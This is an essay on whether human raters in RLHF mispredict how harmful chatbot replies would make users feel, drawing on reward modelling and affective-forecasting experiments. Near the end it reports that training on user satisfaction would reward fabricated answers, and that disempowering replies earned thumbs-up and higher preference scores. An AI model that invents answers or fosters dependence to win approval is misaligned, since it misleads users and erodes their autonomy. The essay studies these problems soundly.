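# Do human raters mispredict how harmful AI outputs would make them feel, and how should reward data correct for it?

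## How raters' judgments train a model, and two ways people mispredict feelings

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare their models' replies, and use the results to train later versions. A preference label is a rater's recorded choice between two outputs, or score for one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from these labels. Some labels depend on a guess about feelings, such as how much a reply would hurt its reader. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades and have found that people get them wrong in fairly regular ways.

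Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them that they'll be fine and that they should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, and suggests one quick practice run and then rest. Suppose the first reply gave the better advice but also said that everyone else manages this without a fuss. To choose between the replies, a calm rater with nothing to present would have to guess how much the contempt would hurt someone who is already panicking.

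### From a rater's choice to a reward

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow users' questions. Then they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score. Finally, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that OpenAI used to train a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the rating. They ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs to compare. The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts.

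What connects the labels to the scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every reply has some positive strength $p$, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply $i$ to reply $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, the chance becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

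where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point means winning about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the gap counts: add ten points to both replies and the prediction does not move.

Training fits the scores to the labels by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all labelled pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply one point higher than the blunt one. The loss on that pair is about 0.31 if the rater chose the warm reply and about 1.31 if the rater chose the blunt one. In the second case, the update raises the blunt reply's score and lowers the warm one's.

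The formula doesn't record why the rater made their choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, in which the reward represents whatever aspects of the reply the rater based their judgment on. If that judgment relied on a mistaken idea of the user's feelings, the reward will include the mistake.

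Using many raters largely cancels out such mistakes when they vary from person to person, but not when raters share them. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unseen raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. That small drop suggests that reward models mostly learn what raters have in common, and most raters are calm while reading about someone who is upset. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias. For labels that depend on predicted feelings, the low bias is an assumption that needs checking.

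Human labels still matter enough that errors in them are worth correcting. Many teams now have AI systems do much of the labelling because it is far cheaper, but Lambert judges that human data has not been completely replaced, and the balance between the two in the latest models is not public. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open dataset of human labels from NVIDIA. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on those labels and also tried generative reward models, which write a critique of a reply before scoring it.

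Another problem, which Ouyang and colleagues noticed early, is that the raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the users wanted. At one stage the team also asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would end up using the output. Judging how an output would make its reader feel also requires speculation, and there is a good deal of research on how people make such predictions.

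### The empathy gap

A person is in a cold state when calm, and in a hot state when under the influence of a strong emotion or bodily drive, such as fear, pain, hunger or craving. An empathy gap is the tendency to underestimate how much an emotional state one is not currently in would change one's own or another person's feelings, preferences and behaviour. In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) review evidence that this happens in both directions. Calm people mispredict hot states. For example, someone who has just eaten a large meal overestimates how well they will resist food later, and someone who faces no audience underestimates how much stage fright would affect them. People in hot states also mispredict calm ones. A hungry person, for instance, expects chocolate cake to be tempting even after a big dinner. Researchers have demonstrated this hot-to-cold error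 less often. Van Boven and colleagues suspect that researchers have chosen to study it less because addiction and other problems that arise in hot states make the cold-to-hot error more pressing.

The rater comparing the two replies is in a cold state and the user is in a hot one, so the rater may underestimate how much the contempt would hurt. But a rater left angry or shaken by an hour of abusive material might overestimate how bad a mildly curt reply would feel to a calm user. Long exposure can also have the opposite effect through desensitisation, which is a weaker emotional reaction after repeated exposure to similar material. Van Boven and colleagues report that desensitised people underestimate how strongly others will react the first time, and someone who reads insults for a living could easily make this mistake.

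Van Boven and colleagues argue that people can't simply imagine being in another emotional state because emotion changes too much at once: what they attend to, how close an event seems, how they interpret anything ambiguous, and what they feel inclined to do next. For example, someone who would take "stop overthinking it" as advice when calm may take it as criticism of their character when frightened. People can observe little of this in themselves even as it happens, so they have little to draw on when they try to imagine it later.

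All this concerns predictions about oneself, but a rater is usually predicting how someone else would feel. Van Boven and colleagues connect the two with their dual judgment model. People first predict how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for the ways they think the other person differs. An error in the self-prediction therefore carries over into the judgment of the other person, even when the adjustment is perfect. Suppose a rater thinks the blunt reply would bother them at 3 on a ten-point scale, when on the night before a talk it would really bother them at 6. The rater correctly adds one point because this user sounds more anxious than the rater is, but arrives at 4 when the true figure is 7.

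Some of the support for this account comes from self-reports. In one study, participants read about three hikers stranded without food in Alaska, and 79% mentioned imagining themselves in the hikers' place when they described what the hikers felt. In another, people reported doing this to a substantial degree even for situations they could never be in, such as women considering a man with testicular cancer and men considering a woman in a dangerous childbirth. Self-reports are weak evidence about how people reached a judgment. A survey at a university gym provides stronger evidence. Some participants were thirsty from exercise, and their thirst was related to their guesses about lost hikers only through their guesses about themselves. These correlations fit the two steps but don't prove that they happen in that order.

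How much people rely on themselves when judging others also varies. When the lost hiker held political views opposed to the participant's own, the participant's current state had much less effect on the guess. Raters might carry less of their own calm into judgments about users who seem unlike them, but those judgments aren't necessarily better. When researchers prompted people to think about how a group differed from their own, those people relied more on gender stereotypes to guess which films the group's members would like.

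### The impact bias

Everything so far suggests that a calm rater will underrate the harm. Research on affective forecasts, which are predictions of how an event would make one feel, gives reason to expect the opposite. A forecast can be wrong about whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be and how long it will last. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies wellbeing, notes that people are very good at predicting whether a feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant. So a rater will rarely miss that contempt is unpleasant to read. Raters are more likely to misjudge how strong the feeling would be and how long it would last.

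Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, define the impact bias as overestimating the intensity and duration of one's emotional reactions to future events. Researchers have found it in forecasts about many events, including romantic breakups, denied tenure, dormitory assignments and unwelcome pregnancy tests. These errors can occur separately. A rater could correctly predict that the panicking user will wince at the blunt reply but wrongly predict that the user will still be upset the next morning. The early work was mostly about duration. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, listed six possible reasons why people expect their feelings to last longer than they do, including imagining the wrong event and holding false theories about what makes people happy. Two others on the list have since become the usual explanations.

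One is focalism, which means thinking only about the event in question and overlooking everything else that will fill the person's time. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, found that football fans made more moderate forecasts about a win or a loss if they had first written out what else they would be doing on a day soon after the game. A rating screen seems likely to produce focalism because it shows the rater only a prompt and two replies. It leaves out the user's dinner, a call from a friend, and the talk itself, which may go well.

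The other is immune neglect. When something bad happens, people explain it away, find fault with whoever did it, or decide that it never mattered much. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system. They work best unnoticed, so people leave them out of their forecasts. Immune neglect applies only to bad events, because these habits repair low moods but don't improve good ones, whereas focalism can also inflate predictions of joy.

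In one study, participants who received unflattering personality feedback were less upset when it came from a computer than from a clinician, and they had not foreseen the difference. Wilson and Gilbert's explanation is that people can easily dismiss a computer's verdict because computers make mistakes. Users might likewise dismiss a rude chatbot's remarks more easily than raters expect. But the result may not carry over from a machine that scored a personality test in the 1990s to a chatbot that someone has confided in for months.

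Researchers also dispute how much of the impact bias is real. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, point out that the typical study asks people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel in general, then later asks how they feel without mentioning the event. Most participants took the first question to be about how they would feel when thinking of the event, so their predictions and later reports were about different feelings. When both questions were explicitly about the event, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. Levine and colleagues accept that focalism plays a part, and they did not test predictions of duration. If they are right, a rater could accurately predict how bad a user will feel while reading an output but overestimate how bad the user will feel over the whole evening.

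### Which way the error runs

Forecast error is predicted feeling minus experienced feeling, so a positive number means overprediction. For the same rater and the same pair of replies, the empathy gap implies that they will underpredict the harm done by the blunt reply, giving a negative error, while the impact bias implies that they will overpredict it.

Van Boven and colleagues think the two findings conflict less than they appear to. They argue that studies of the impact bias measure reported feelings, while studies of the empathy gap measure attitudes, preferences and behaviour. In both cases, people fail to foresee an active response to the emotion, either talking themselves out of it or doing something to escape it. If so, a rater could make both errors about the same user, who gets over the insult faster than the rater expects but is also more likely than expected to call in sick and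 skip the talk.

They also suggest that people can underestimate the feelings themselves, depending on where the situation directs their attention. People who had recently gone through a breakup underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day, when they couldn't avoid the subject. When ordinary life draws attention elsewhere, people overestimate how strongly they will feel. A rater can seldom tell whether the user who wrote the prompt will lie awake rereading the reply, as in the first case, or close the window and go out to dinner, as in the second.

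Wilson and Gilbert accept that people in a cold state sometimes underestimate how strongly they would feel in a hot one, but they think overestimation is more common. Their judgment is about the events psychologists have chosen to study, and overestimation may not be more common with chatbot replies. No published study seems to have directly measured how accurately people who rate AI outputs predict their own feelings.

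Correcting the labels requires knowing the sign of the error. Suppose raters predict that a reply will cause distress of 6 out of 10. If users report 4, the error is +2, and subtracting two points fixes it. If users report 8, the error is −2, and the same subtraction doubles it.

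## Deciding what the label should record

Subtracting two points from a distress rating helps only if the developer wanted the label to record distress. If a rater marked the blunt reply down because the company forbids its chatbot to belittle users, the label isn't a prediction of anyone's feelings. It therefore has no forecast error, and subtracting points would make it worse.

### Six things a harm label can record

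The blunt reply gave the panicking user sound advice and added that everyone else manages this without a fuss. A developer who wants to know how harmful the reply was could ask any of these questions.

| What the label records | Example question | Does answering require an affective forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply broke a rule | Does the reply belittle the user? | Usually not |
| What the rater feels now | How much does this reply bother you? | No |
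| What the rater would feel as the user | How much would it bother you the night before your own talk? | Yes |
| What a different user would feel | How much would it bother the person who wrote this prompt? | Yes |
| What users did feel | (To the user) How did this reply make you feel? | No |
| What users think of it later | (To the user, a week on) Are you glad you got this reply? | No |

Some rules implicitly require raters to make a prediction. To apply a ban on replies that could lead someone to hurt themselves, a rater has to guess what a desperate person would do, and the empathy gap affects predictions of behaviour as well as feelings. A ban on belittling users requires no such guess, because a rater can find the belittling words on the page. Judging whether a recipe for poison would work also requires a prediction, but it is about chemistry, so neither the empathy gap nor the impact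 bias applies.

A developer may turn a rater's report of their present feeling into a forecast of how a user would feel. If a calm rater honestly reports being bothered at 2 out of 10, and the developer takes that as the user's distress, the developer has made the cold-to-hot error, even though the rater made no prediction. Desensitisation can lower the rating further, since the rater may have read forty insults that morning.

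Raters can make both errors when they imagine themselves as the user, and the errors carry over when they imagine somebody else. Developers can avoid some of this imagining by recruiting raters from the groups concerned. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) recruited one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and one of people who were neither, and had all of them rate the same online comments. The pools' ratings differed significantly on comments about those groups. Unlike raters in some earlier work, these raters didn't have to imagine belonging to a group, but they were still being paid to read comments that nobody had aimed at them.

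In the survey of 17,280 people behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had experienced harassment, LGBTQ+ people, and young adults were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Questions about "the user" therefore need to specify which user, because otherwise each rater will choose one.

Users who report what they felt don't have to forecast anything. But someone who closed the window in disgust may never see the survey, and the answer depends on when the survey arrives. To record how users judge the chat later, the survey has to be delayed, because asking them straight after the chat whether they will regret it still requires a forecast.

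### What published instructions ask for

Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions that their raters followed when evaluating the finished models, and these mix several targets. Their definition of "harmless" covers physical, psychological and social harm, but most of the examples are rules, such as not using threatening language. When two outputs were harmful in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to harm an end user, which is a prediction about someone else. For borderline cases the guiding question was "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". That is a forecast about oneself as the user. It matters most when the other criteria haven't settled the choice, so an error in it could easily decide the label. (For the training labels, the team had told raters to put helpfulness first.)

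OpenAI also chose whom to hire partly by their forecasts of how text would make people feel. It had applicants and its researchers flag sensitive text, defined as anything that "could elicit strong negative feelings", and looked for roughly 75% agreement. If the researchers underestimated how much some kinds of text upset people, the test would have favoured applicants who underestimated it too.

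Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion", according to its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. The last clause requires raters to make a forecast. A press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, gives an earlier wording, "likely to make you leave a discussion". The change from "you" to "someone" means that raters predict a stranger's behaviour instead of their own. Both versions concern behaviour, and according to Van Boven and colleagues, people tend to underestimate how much emotion will affect behaviour. OpenAI's raters used almost the same definition in a separate toxicity task, but it omitted the clause about leaving and so required no forecast. Perspective API closes on December 31,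 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the definition will remain in datasets such as the one that Goyal and colleagues released.

In some projects the rater is the user. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,396 people talk to language models about topics they chose and rate each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so no rater had to imagine being the person who asked. But a paid participant chatting about religion or politics is probably much calmer than someone who writes to a chatbot in a panic, so these ratings may still not reflect how a reply would feel to someone in that state.

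Participants in PRISM also rated whether their favourite reply "was safe and doesn't risk harm to myself and others", and the average score was 85 out of 100. With a single slider, they couldn't record that a reply was harmless to them but dangerous to someone else. For most attributes, such as fluency and factuality, participants' ratings of the reply correlated strongly with how much they said the attribute had influenced their choice. Safety was the exception, so a participant's choice of reply may be weak evidence of how safe they thought it was.

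Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked mainly about consequences. Their 100 participants rated 150 prompts, imagining that an AI assistant had given each one "a helpful and accurate response". The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about how to traffic children across borders. Prompts with signs of child harm, self-harm or crime tended to get higher ratings, while those with signs of psychological harm tended to get lower ones. Nobody measured how much pain the replies would have caused, so the lower ratings don't show that calm raters underrate emotional pain. With child trafficking at the top of the scale, raters would naturally place hurt feelings near the bottom.

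The DICES dataset, in which raters judged conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot, comes closest to a list of rules. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes question sets on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, but none on feelings. "Harmful content" means content that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces an item in which raters had to say whether they perceived the chatbot's last reply "to be unsafe overall". The chatbot had told someone that they didn't have to talk to it if they didn't want to, which a lonely user might find wounding. The question's examples of safety issues were things like violence, slurs and false claims, so a careful rater could reasonably call the reply safe.

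Raters can also interpret a question differently without anyone noticing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. "Harmful" is at least as open to interpretation. Many ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms change when raters answer the same question again. Checking for such changes won't reveal this problem, though, because a rater can misread a question in the same way every time.

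### How emotion enters raters' judgments

Raters mention feelings when the form has space for comments. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The form had questions about bias, sexual content and violence, and an optional space for comments. About two-thirds of the raters used that space, leaving 5,372 comments.

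Raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times, against 62 for sadness. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images that raters had not judged harmful. One rater wrote that a picture was scary if you didn't know the red was paint. Evidently people can be frightened by an image and still call it harmless, so a label that records only whether they judged it harmful leaves out the fear. Anger seems different. In angry comments, raters mostly called an image offensive, inaccurate or unfair to some group, which is closer to a moral judgment than to a report of being hurt.

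We can't tell from these comments how much emotion drives the ratings. Only about 17% of ratings came with a comment, and people who reacted strongly may have been more likely to write one. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the comments by moral theme, and found that comments about purity, which psychologists link to disgust, accompanied higher harm ratings. But in a test on posts that people had already labelled, GPT-4o was right only 31% of the time when it flagged purity, and it missed 80% of the posts about purity.

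The study's most useful feature for designing labels is that raters scored, from 0 to 4, both how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The average score for others was higher in every ethnic group and among both men and women, with a difference ranging from 0.14 points among Black raters to 0.39 among Latinx raters. Nobody asked those others for their reactions, so it's unclear whether raters overestimated them or rightly allowed for people more sensitive than themselves.

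One image in the study came from a prompt containing the n-word. Every Black rater labelled it safe, and every other rater labelled it unsafe. The labels don't show whether the other raters were guessing how Black viewers would react or applying a rule against racial slurs. If they were guessing, they were wrong about the Black raters in the study, but if they were applying a rule, there is no forecast to correct.

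### Is harm what the user feels?

The case for using experienced feeling as the standard is that it measures how replies actually affect users. A reply that ruins someone's evening does them real harm even if it breaks no rule. When a reply alarms every rater but doesn't trouble its readers, it is hard to say who benefits from labeling it harmful. Overprotection also harms users. A patient who wants a plain answer about a prognosis gets less from a model that has learned from raters' exaggerated forecasts to add reassurance to every reply. Users are also better placed than raters or policy writers to know how a reply made them feel.

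One objection to recording experienced feeling is that people get used to bad treatment. If a companion chatbot belittles a lonely user every day, the user might report distress of 7 out of 10 in the first week but only 1 by the third month. A reward based on the latest reports would then barely penalize the contempt, although the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. A defender of experienced feeling can answer that the developer should add up the distress over all three months and include what the user has lost in confidence and friendships. That is a better measure, but it only partly answers the objection, because a user who has come to expect contempt may no longer feel any loss. To see that something has gone wrong, one has to compare the user's life with the one they would otherwise have had.

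It also seems possible to wrong someone without hurting them. The remark about everyone else managing is contemptuous even if the panicking user laughs it off. Such cases may be common, because people readily explain insults away, and it would be odd if their resilience made the insult acceptable. A company that knowingly sells a chatbot that talks to its customers like this is treating them badly, whether or not the chatbot itself can wrong anybody. A chatbot may not be able to, since an insult normally expresses somebody's low opinion and a chatbot may not have one. People who think that only suffering matters will reject this argument, but they could still want a rule against contempt, because it protects the users who don't laugh it off.

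The objection that seems decisive to me—

and it needs no theory of insults—is that many dangerous outputs upset nobody who reads them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, for example by helping a hacker to attack critical infrastructure. The hacker is delighted with a good answer. The people who lose their electricity never see the chat, and no survey of users will reach them.

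Asking users whether a reply was appropriate, instead of how it felt, may not help much. In the user study of refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained about 0.04%.

Feelings can mislead even when only the user is at risk. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining the refusals made them more satisfying, but average satisfaction was still slightly lower when the system sometimes refused and explained why (3.21) than when it never refused (3.38). Training a model only on satisfaction would therefore reward it for inventing answers.

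*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found something similar in feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than usual, although the researchers think users would regret some of this disempowerment. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Users' later judgments might show regret that the thumbs-up didn't, but they are an imperfect standard too. The researchers allow that some people may simply want to defer to an AI, and a user who has deferred for a year may see nothing to regret.

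How readers actually feel is therefore a good standard for judging the distress an output causes them, but a poor one for judging harm in general.

### Which labels should record feelings

A developer can decide what the label should record by asking whether the output would still be a problem if the reader felt nothing. If it wouldn't, the label should record feelings. For example, a needlessly graphic description of an injury does no harm to a reader it doesn't disturb. If the output would still be a problem, as with working instructions for attacking a power grid, the label should record the broken rule or the likely consequences, and raters should ignore the reader's feelings. When the reader is likely to be pleased now and sorry later, as with flattery or a confident false answer, the developer should check the facts where possible and ask users again after a delay.

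When a label records feelings, the best source is what users report at the time. If raters forecast those feelings instead, the data should mark their ratings as forecasts and specify whose feelings they predict and over what period. The period matters because a rating of 6 for distress while reading needs a different correction from a 6 for distress the next morning.

The blunt reply needs two labels, one for whether it belittled the user and one for how much it upset them. It belittled the user even if the user laughed. If a rater had to guess how upset the user was, only that guess needs correcting for forecast error.

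## Estimating the direction of the error from experiments on people

Nobody has settled whether raters tend to overestimate or underestimate how distressed a chatbot user would be. But in experiments, psychologists have compared what some people predicted with how others reacted when they were snubbed, heard staged racist remarks, were asked degrading questions in job interviews or read harrowing news.

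The best experiments measure both what people predict and what someone then feels. Many measure only predictions, and show that these change with the state of the person predicting. Suppose people who feel hurt rate the pain of an insult at 6 out of 10, and comfortable people rate it at 4. The two groups can't both be right about how much the insult hurts the average person, but we can't tell from their ratings which is closer.

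### Outsiders underrate the pain of exclusion

*Empathy Gaps for Social Pain* (Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald, 2011) provides the most relevant evidence that calm people underrate hurt feelings. Its five experiments used Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant throws a virtual ball with two other players. Participants believed the other players were people, but a program controlled them. The participant received a third of the throws in the fair version and only a tenth in the excluding version.

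In the first experiment, students played one of the versions or didn't play at all, and then predicted how they would feel after five unpleasant events. Two were rejections (being left out of a party by friends and being turned down for a date), and the others were a bad grade, a spider in the bed and a stolen wallet. They rated each event on an 11-point scale of faces in increasing pain. Those who had just played the excluding version rated the rejections at 4.6 on average, against 3.7 for those who had played the fair one, according to Live Science's *'Empathy Gap'*. Their ratings of the other three events were no higher, so the game hadn't just made them rate everything as worse.

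The second experiment tested whether any unpleasant experience would have the same effect. Some players received their fair share of throws, then were told that the game was really a test of memory and intelligence and that they had scored below average. The bad news didn't raise their ratings of how much rejection hurts. If the same holds for raters, feeling miserable for an unrelated reason won't help them judge that pain.

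Neither experiment shows that the comfortable students were wrong. The third comes closer because it compares estimates of a person's pain with that person's own report. One participant played the version of the game that excluded them while another watched, and afterwards the watcher estimated how much pain the player had felt. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) reports that watchers who thought they were on a different team underestimated the player's pain. Those who thought they were on the player's team gave estimates that didn't differ reliably from the players' own reports.

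Most raters, like a watcher from another team, see the whole exchange, but nothing in it happens to them or to anyone on their side. A rater who identifies with the user, perhaps because they have the same job or illness, might be more accurate.

In the fourth experiment, players rated their mood straight after the game and tried to recall it a week later. Those from the fair version remembered accurately, but those from the excluding version remembered feeling significantly better than they had reported at the time. So raters who once lay awake before giving a talk may have forgotten how bad it was. Such forgetting could also distort measurements of forecast error. If a rater predicts distress of 6, and a user who felt 6 at the time recalls it as 4 a week later, the correct forecast will look like an error of +2.

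The fifth experiment is the most like rating. Middle school teachers played either a version of the game that excluded them or a fair one, then read a short account of a boy, Roger, bullying an overweight girl, Anna, by shouting "earthquake" as she walked past. Teachers who had been excluded rated the bullying as more painful for Anna and wanted the school to give her more support. They also chose a harsher punishment for Roger, 4.8 against 3.8 from the other teachers, on a scale from 1 (no punishment) to 7 (the school's maximum). For Anna's pain, Live Science gives average ratings of 5.5 after exclusion and 4.3 after the fair game, though it attributes these to students.

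Like a rater, each teacher read a few lines about an insult to someone else, scored the pain, and then made a decision that seems to have depended on the score. But Anna was fictional, so nobody can check which teachers judged her pain correctly. The results from the watchers in the third experiment give some reason to think the teachers who had just been left out were right.

Being hurt may not always make people more responsive to others, though. *Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy* used recordings of the brain's electrical activity and found, roughly, that exclusion reduces people's empathy for pain. This seems to conflict with the lesson from Cyberball.

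*Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* reports that exclusion weakened a late stage of people's response to others' pain. If abusive material leaves raters feeling isolated, they might therefore become more alert to exclusion but less moved by other kinds of pain.

Paying people to predict accurately doesn't seem to remove empathy gaps. Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants received a coffee mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others acted as buyers' agents, who had $10 to make a single offer and kept whatever was left if the owner accepted. The agents guessed that owners would want $5.45 on average, but the owners wanted $7.38. Only a quarter of the offers succeeded, and the agents earned an average of $0.93, when the best offer would have earned them $1.50.

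In a related study, buyers underestimated owners' prices by $1.41 for a chocolate bar but by only $0.56 for a highlighter pen. Van Boven and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger emotions that chocolate arouses. If prediction errors grow with the strength of the emotion, raters may misjudge severe outputs by more than mild ones, though trading goods is very different from reading an insult.

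### Bystanders overrate their reaction to racism

*Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues, 2009) found a large error in the opposite direction. The study recruited 120 non-Black volunteers of various races. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes the set-up. A volunteer sat in a room with two actors, one Black and one white, whom they took for fellow participants. The Black actor left to use a phone and bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. The white actor then said nothing, complained that this was typical of Black people, or used a severe racial slur. When the Black actor came back, the volunteer filled in a survey about their state of mind and chose one of the two as a partner for a word task.

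Only half of the volunteers went through this. The other half heard a description of it and predicted how they would feel and whom they would choose. They expected either remark to upset them a great deal, but volunteers who heard a remark were no more distressed than those who heard nothing. Between 10% and 20% of the forecasters said they would choose the white actor, but 63% of the volunteers in the room did.

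Another group of forecasters saw the scene more vividly, in a video filmed from the volunteer's point of view, but still predicted more distress than people in the room reported. In this group, 17% said they would choose the white actor, compared with 73% of those who experienced the scene.

The forecasters may have given the respectable answer. Yong replies that volunteers in the room were under the same pressure to look unprejudiced and still behaved differently. That is only partly convincing, because condemning racism on a questionnaire is easy, whereas rejecting someone sitting in the room may be awkward. Condemning an output is also easy for raters, so when they predict that a slur would upset them badly, they may be expressing disapproval as much as making a forecast.

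It is also unclear why the people in the room reported so little distress. Dunn, one of the researchers, suggests in York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* that people may reinterpret such a remark as a joke or harmless. That would be an example of immune neglect, since the forecasters didn't expect this reinterpretation. The volunteers might instead have felt distress and played it down. The team was already studying physiological reactions to racial slurs when it published these results, which could help separate the two explanations.

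The experiment fits badly with the suggestion that people overpredict their feelings but underpredict how much those feelings will change their behaviour. The forecasters overpredicted both how upset they would be and how likely they would be to shun the person who upset them.

These findings don't show that racist remarks hurt their targets less than people think, because the volunteers weren't Black, the remark wasn't about them, and the Black actor was out of the room. A white rater could overpredict their own outrage at a slur and still underpredict the distress of a Black user who reads it.

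Bystanders aren't always indifferent, either. In later online experiments with 4,413 participants, white observers of a Cyberball game reported more guilt, anger and sadness when players severely ostracised a Black player than when the player left out was white. Kawakami and colleagues may have found indifference partly because, in their scene, one remark passed quickly and a task followed.

People who evaluate others from a written file can also overpredict their own bad feelings. In an online experiment, 322 adults played employers and considered Black and white applicants with or without a criminal record. They forecast more negative emotion about applicants with a record, and the more negative emotion they forecast, the less favourable their hiring decisions were. When they learned the simulated outcome, they felt less negative emotion than they had forecast. Their forecasts of positive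 emotion showed no reliable error.

This resembles preference labelling in that an inaccurate forecast seems to have influenced a judgment about someone else. But nobody was really hired, and the participants had little reason to feel strongly about the outcome. An employer who had to work beside the applicant for a year might have felt much more strongly.

### Expecting anger and feeling fear

So far this section has treated distress as a single quantity that people predict too high or too low, but people can also expect the wrong emotion. Woodzicka and LaFrance's *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* compared women who imagined being asked sexually harassing questions in a job interview with women who were asked such questions in what they believed was a real interview. The women who imagined it tended to expect anger, while the women who went through it reported fear more often than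 anger.

A blog article about the experiment, *why women dont report sexual harassment* (2017), explains that some interviewees got harassing questions and others got merely surprising ones. The harassed women reported significantly more fear. Hidden cameras also showed them smiling more, with false smiles presumably meant to appease the interviewer. A reader of Mind Hacks, which first published the article, objected that "fear" was an odd word for what sounded more like social discomfort in front of someone in authority. Whether the harassed women felt fear or discomfort, the women who only imagined the interview had expected to feel something else.

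A single rating of how upset a user would be can hide errors about specific emotions. Suppose a rater expects a reply to cause anger of 7 and fear of 2, but the user feels anger of 3 and fear of 6. The errors of +4 for anger and −4 for fear cancel out when the two emotions are averaged into one distress score, even though the rater has badly misunderstood the user's reaction.

The false smiles suggest that polite behaviour is weak evidence that no harm occurred. A user who thanks a contemptuous chatbot may be doing what the interviewees did, especially if they need something from it, such as help with a benefits claim. But a chatbot usually has less power over a user than an interviewer has over an applicant, so fear may be less common among users.

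Experiments like this are rare because they expose people to harm without their consent. To compare real harassment with imagined harassment, the researchers employed a man to harass women who hadn't agreed to it, and the blog article raises the question of whether the topic was important enough to justify that. As a result, much of the evidence on forecast error comes from events that happen anyway, such as elections and exams, or from mild ones such as a ball game.

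### Experienced raters and first-time readers

A rater who has worked on safety data for a year has read far more abuse than most users ever will. Campbell, O'Brien and colleagues studied this kind of familiarity in five experiments, published as *Too much experience* (2014). They note that personal experience often makes people better at judging others' feelings, but found that too much can make them worse.

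In one experiment, participants copied out a mildly amusing joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny, thought other people would find it less funny, and were less likely to share it (Duke Today, 2014). Van Boven and colleagues specify that participants were estimating how amused others would be on first hearing the joke. How often a participant copied the joke doesn't affect how funny a stranger will find it, so repetition must have distorted the estimates.

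It also seems fairly clear that the participants who had copied the joke only once were closer to the truth, because they were almost newcomers themselves and their own amusement was a reasonable guide to a newcomer's. This makes the result easier to interpret than the difference between the two groups of teachers.

The same thing happened with shocking pictures of Lady Gaga, impressive pictures of motorcycle stunts and the noise of vacuum cleaners. The noise is the most relevant to harm because it is plainly unpleasant. Participants who had got used to it underestimated how much it would annoy someone hearing it for the first time.

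Van Boven and colleagues attribute this to people not noticing that their reactions fade. People then judge how strong the material is by the reaction that remains. Raters may therefore sincerely believe that an insult is mild because their own reaction to it has faded.

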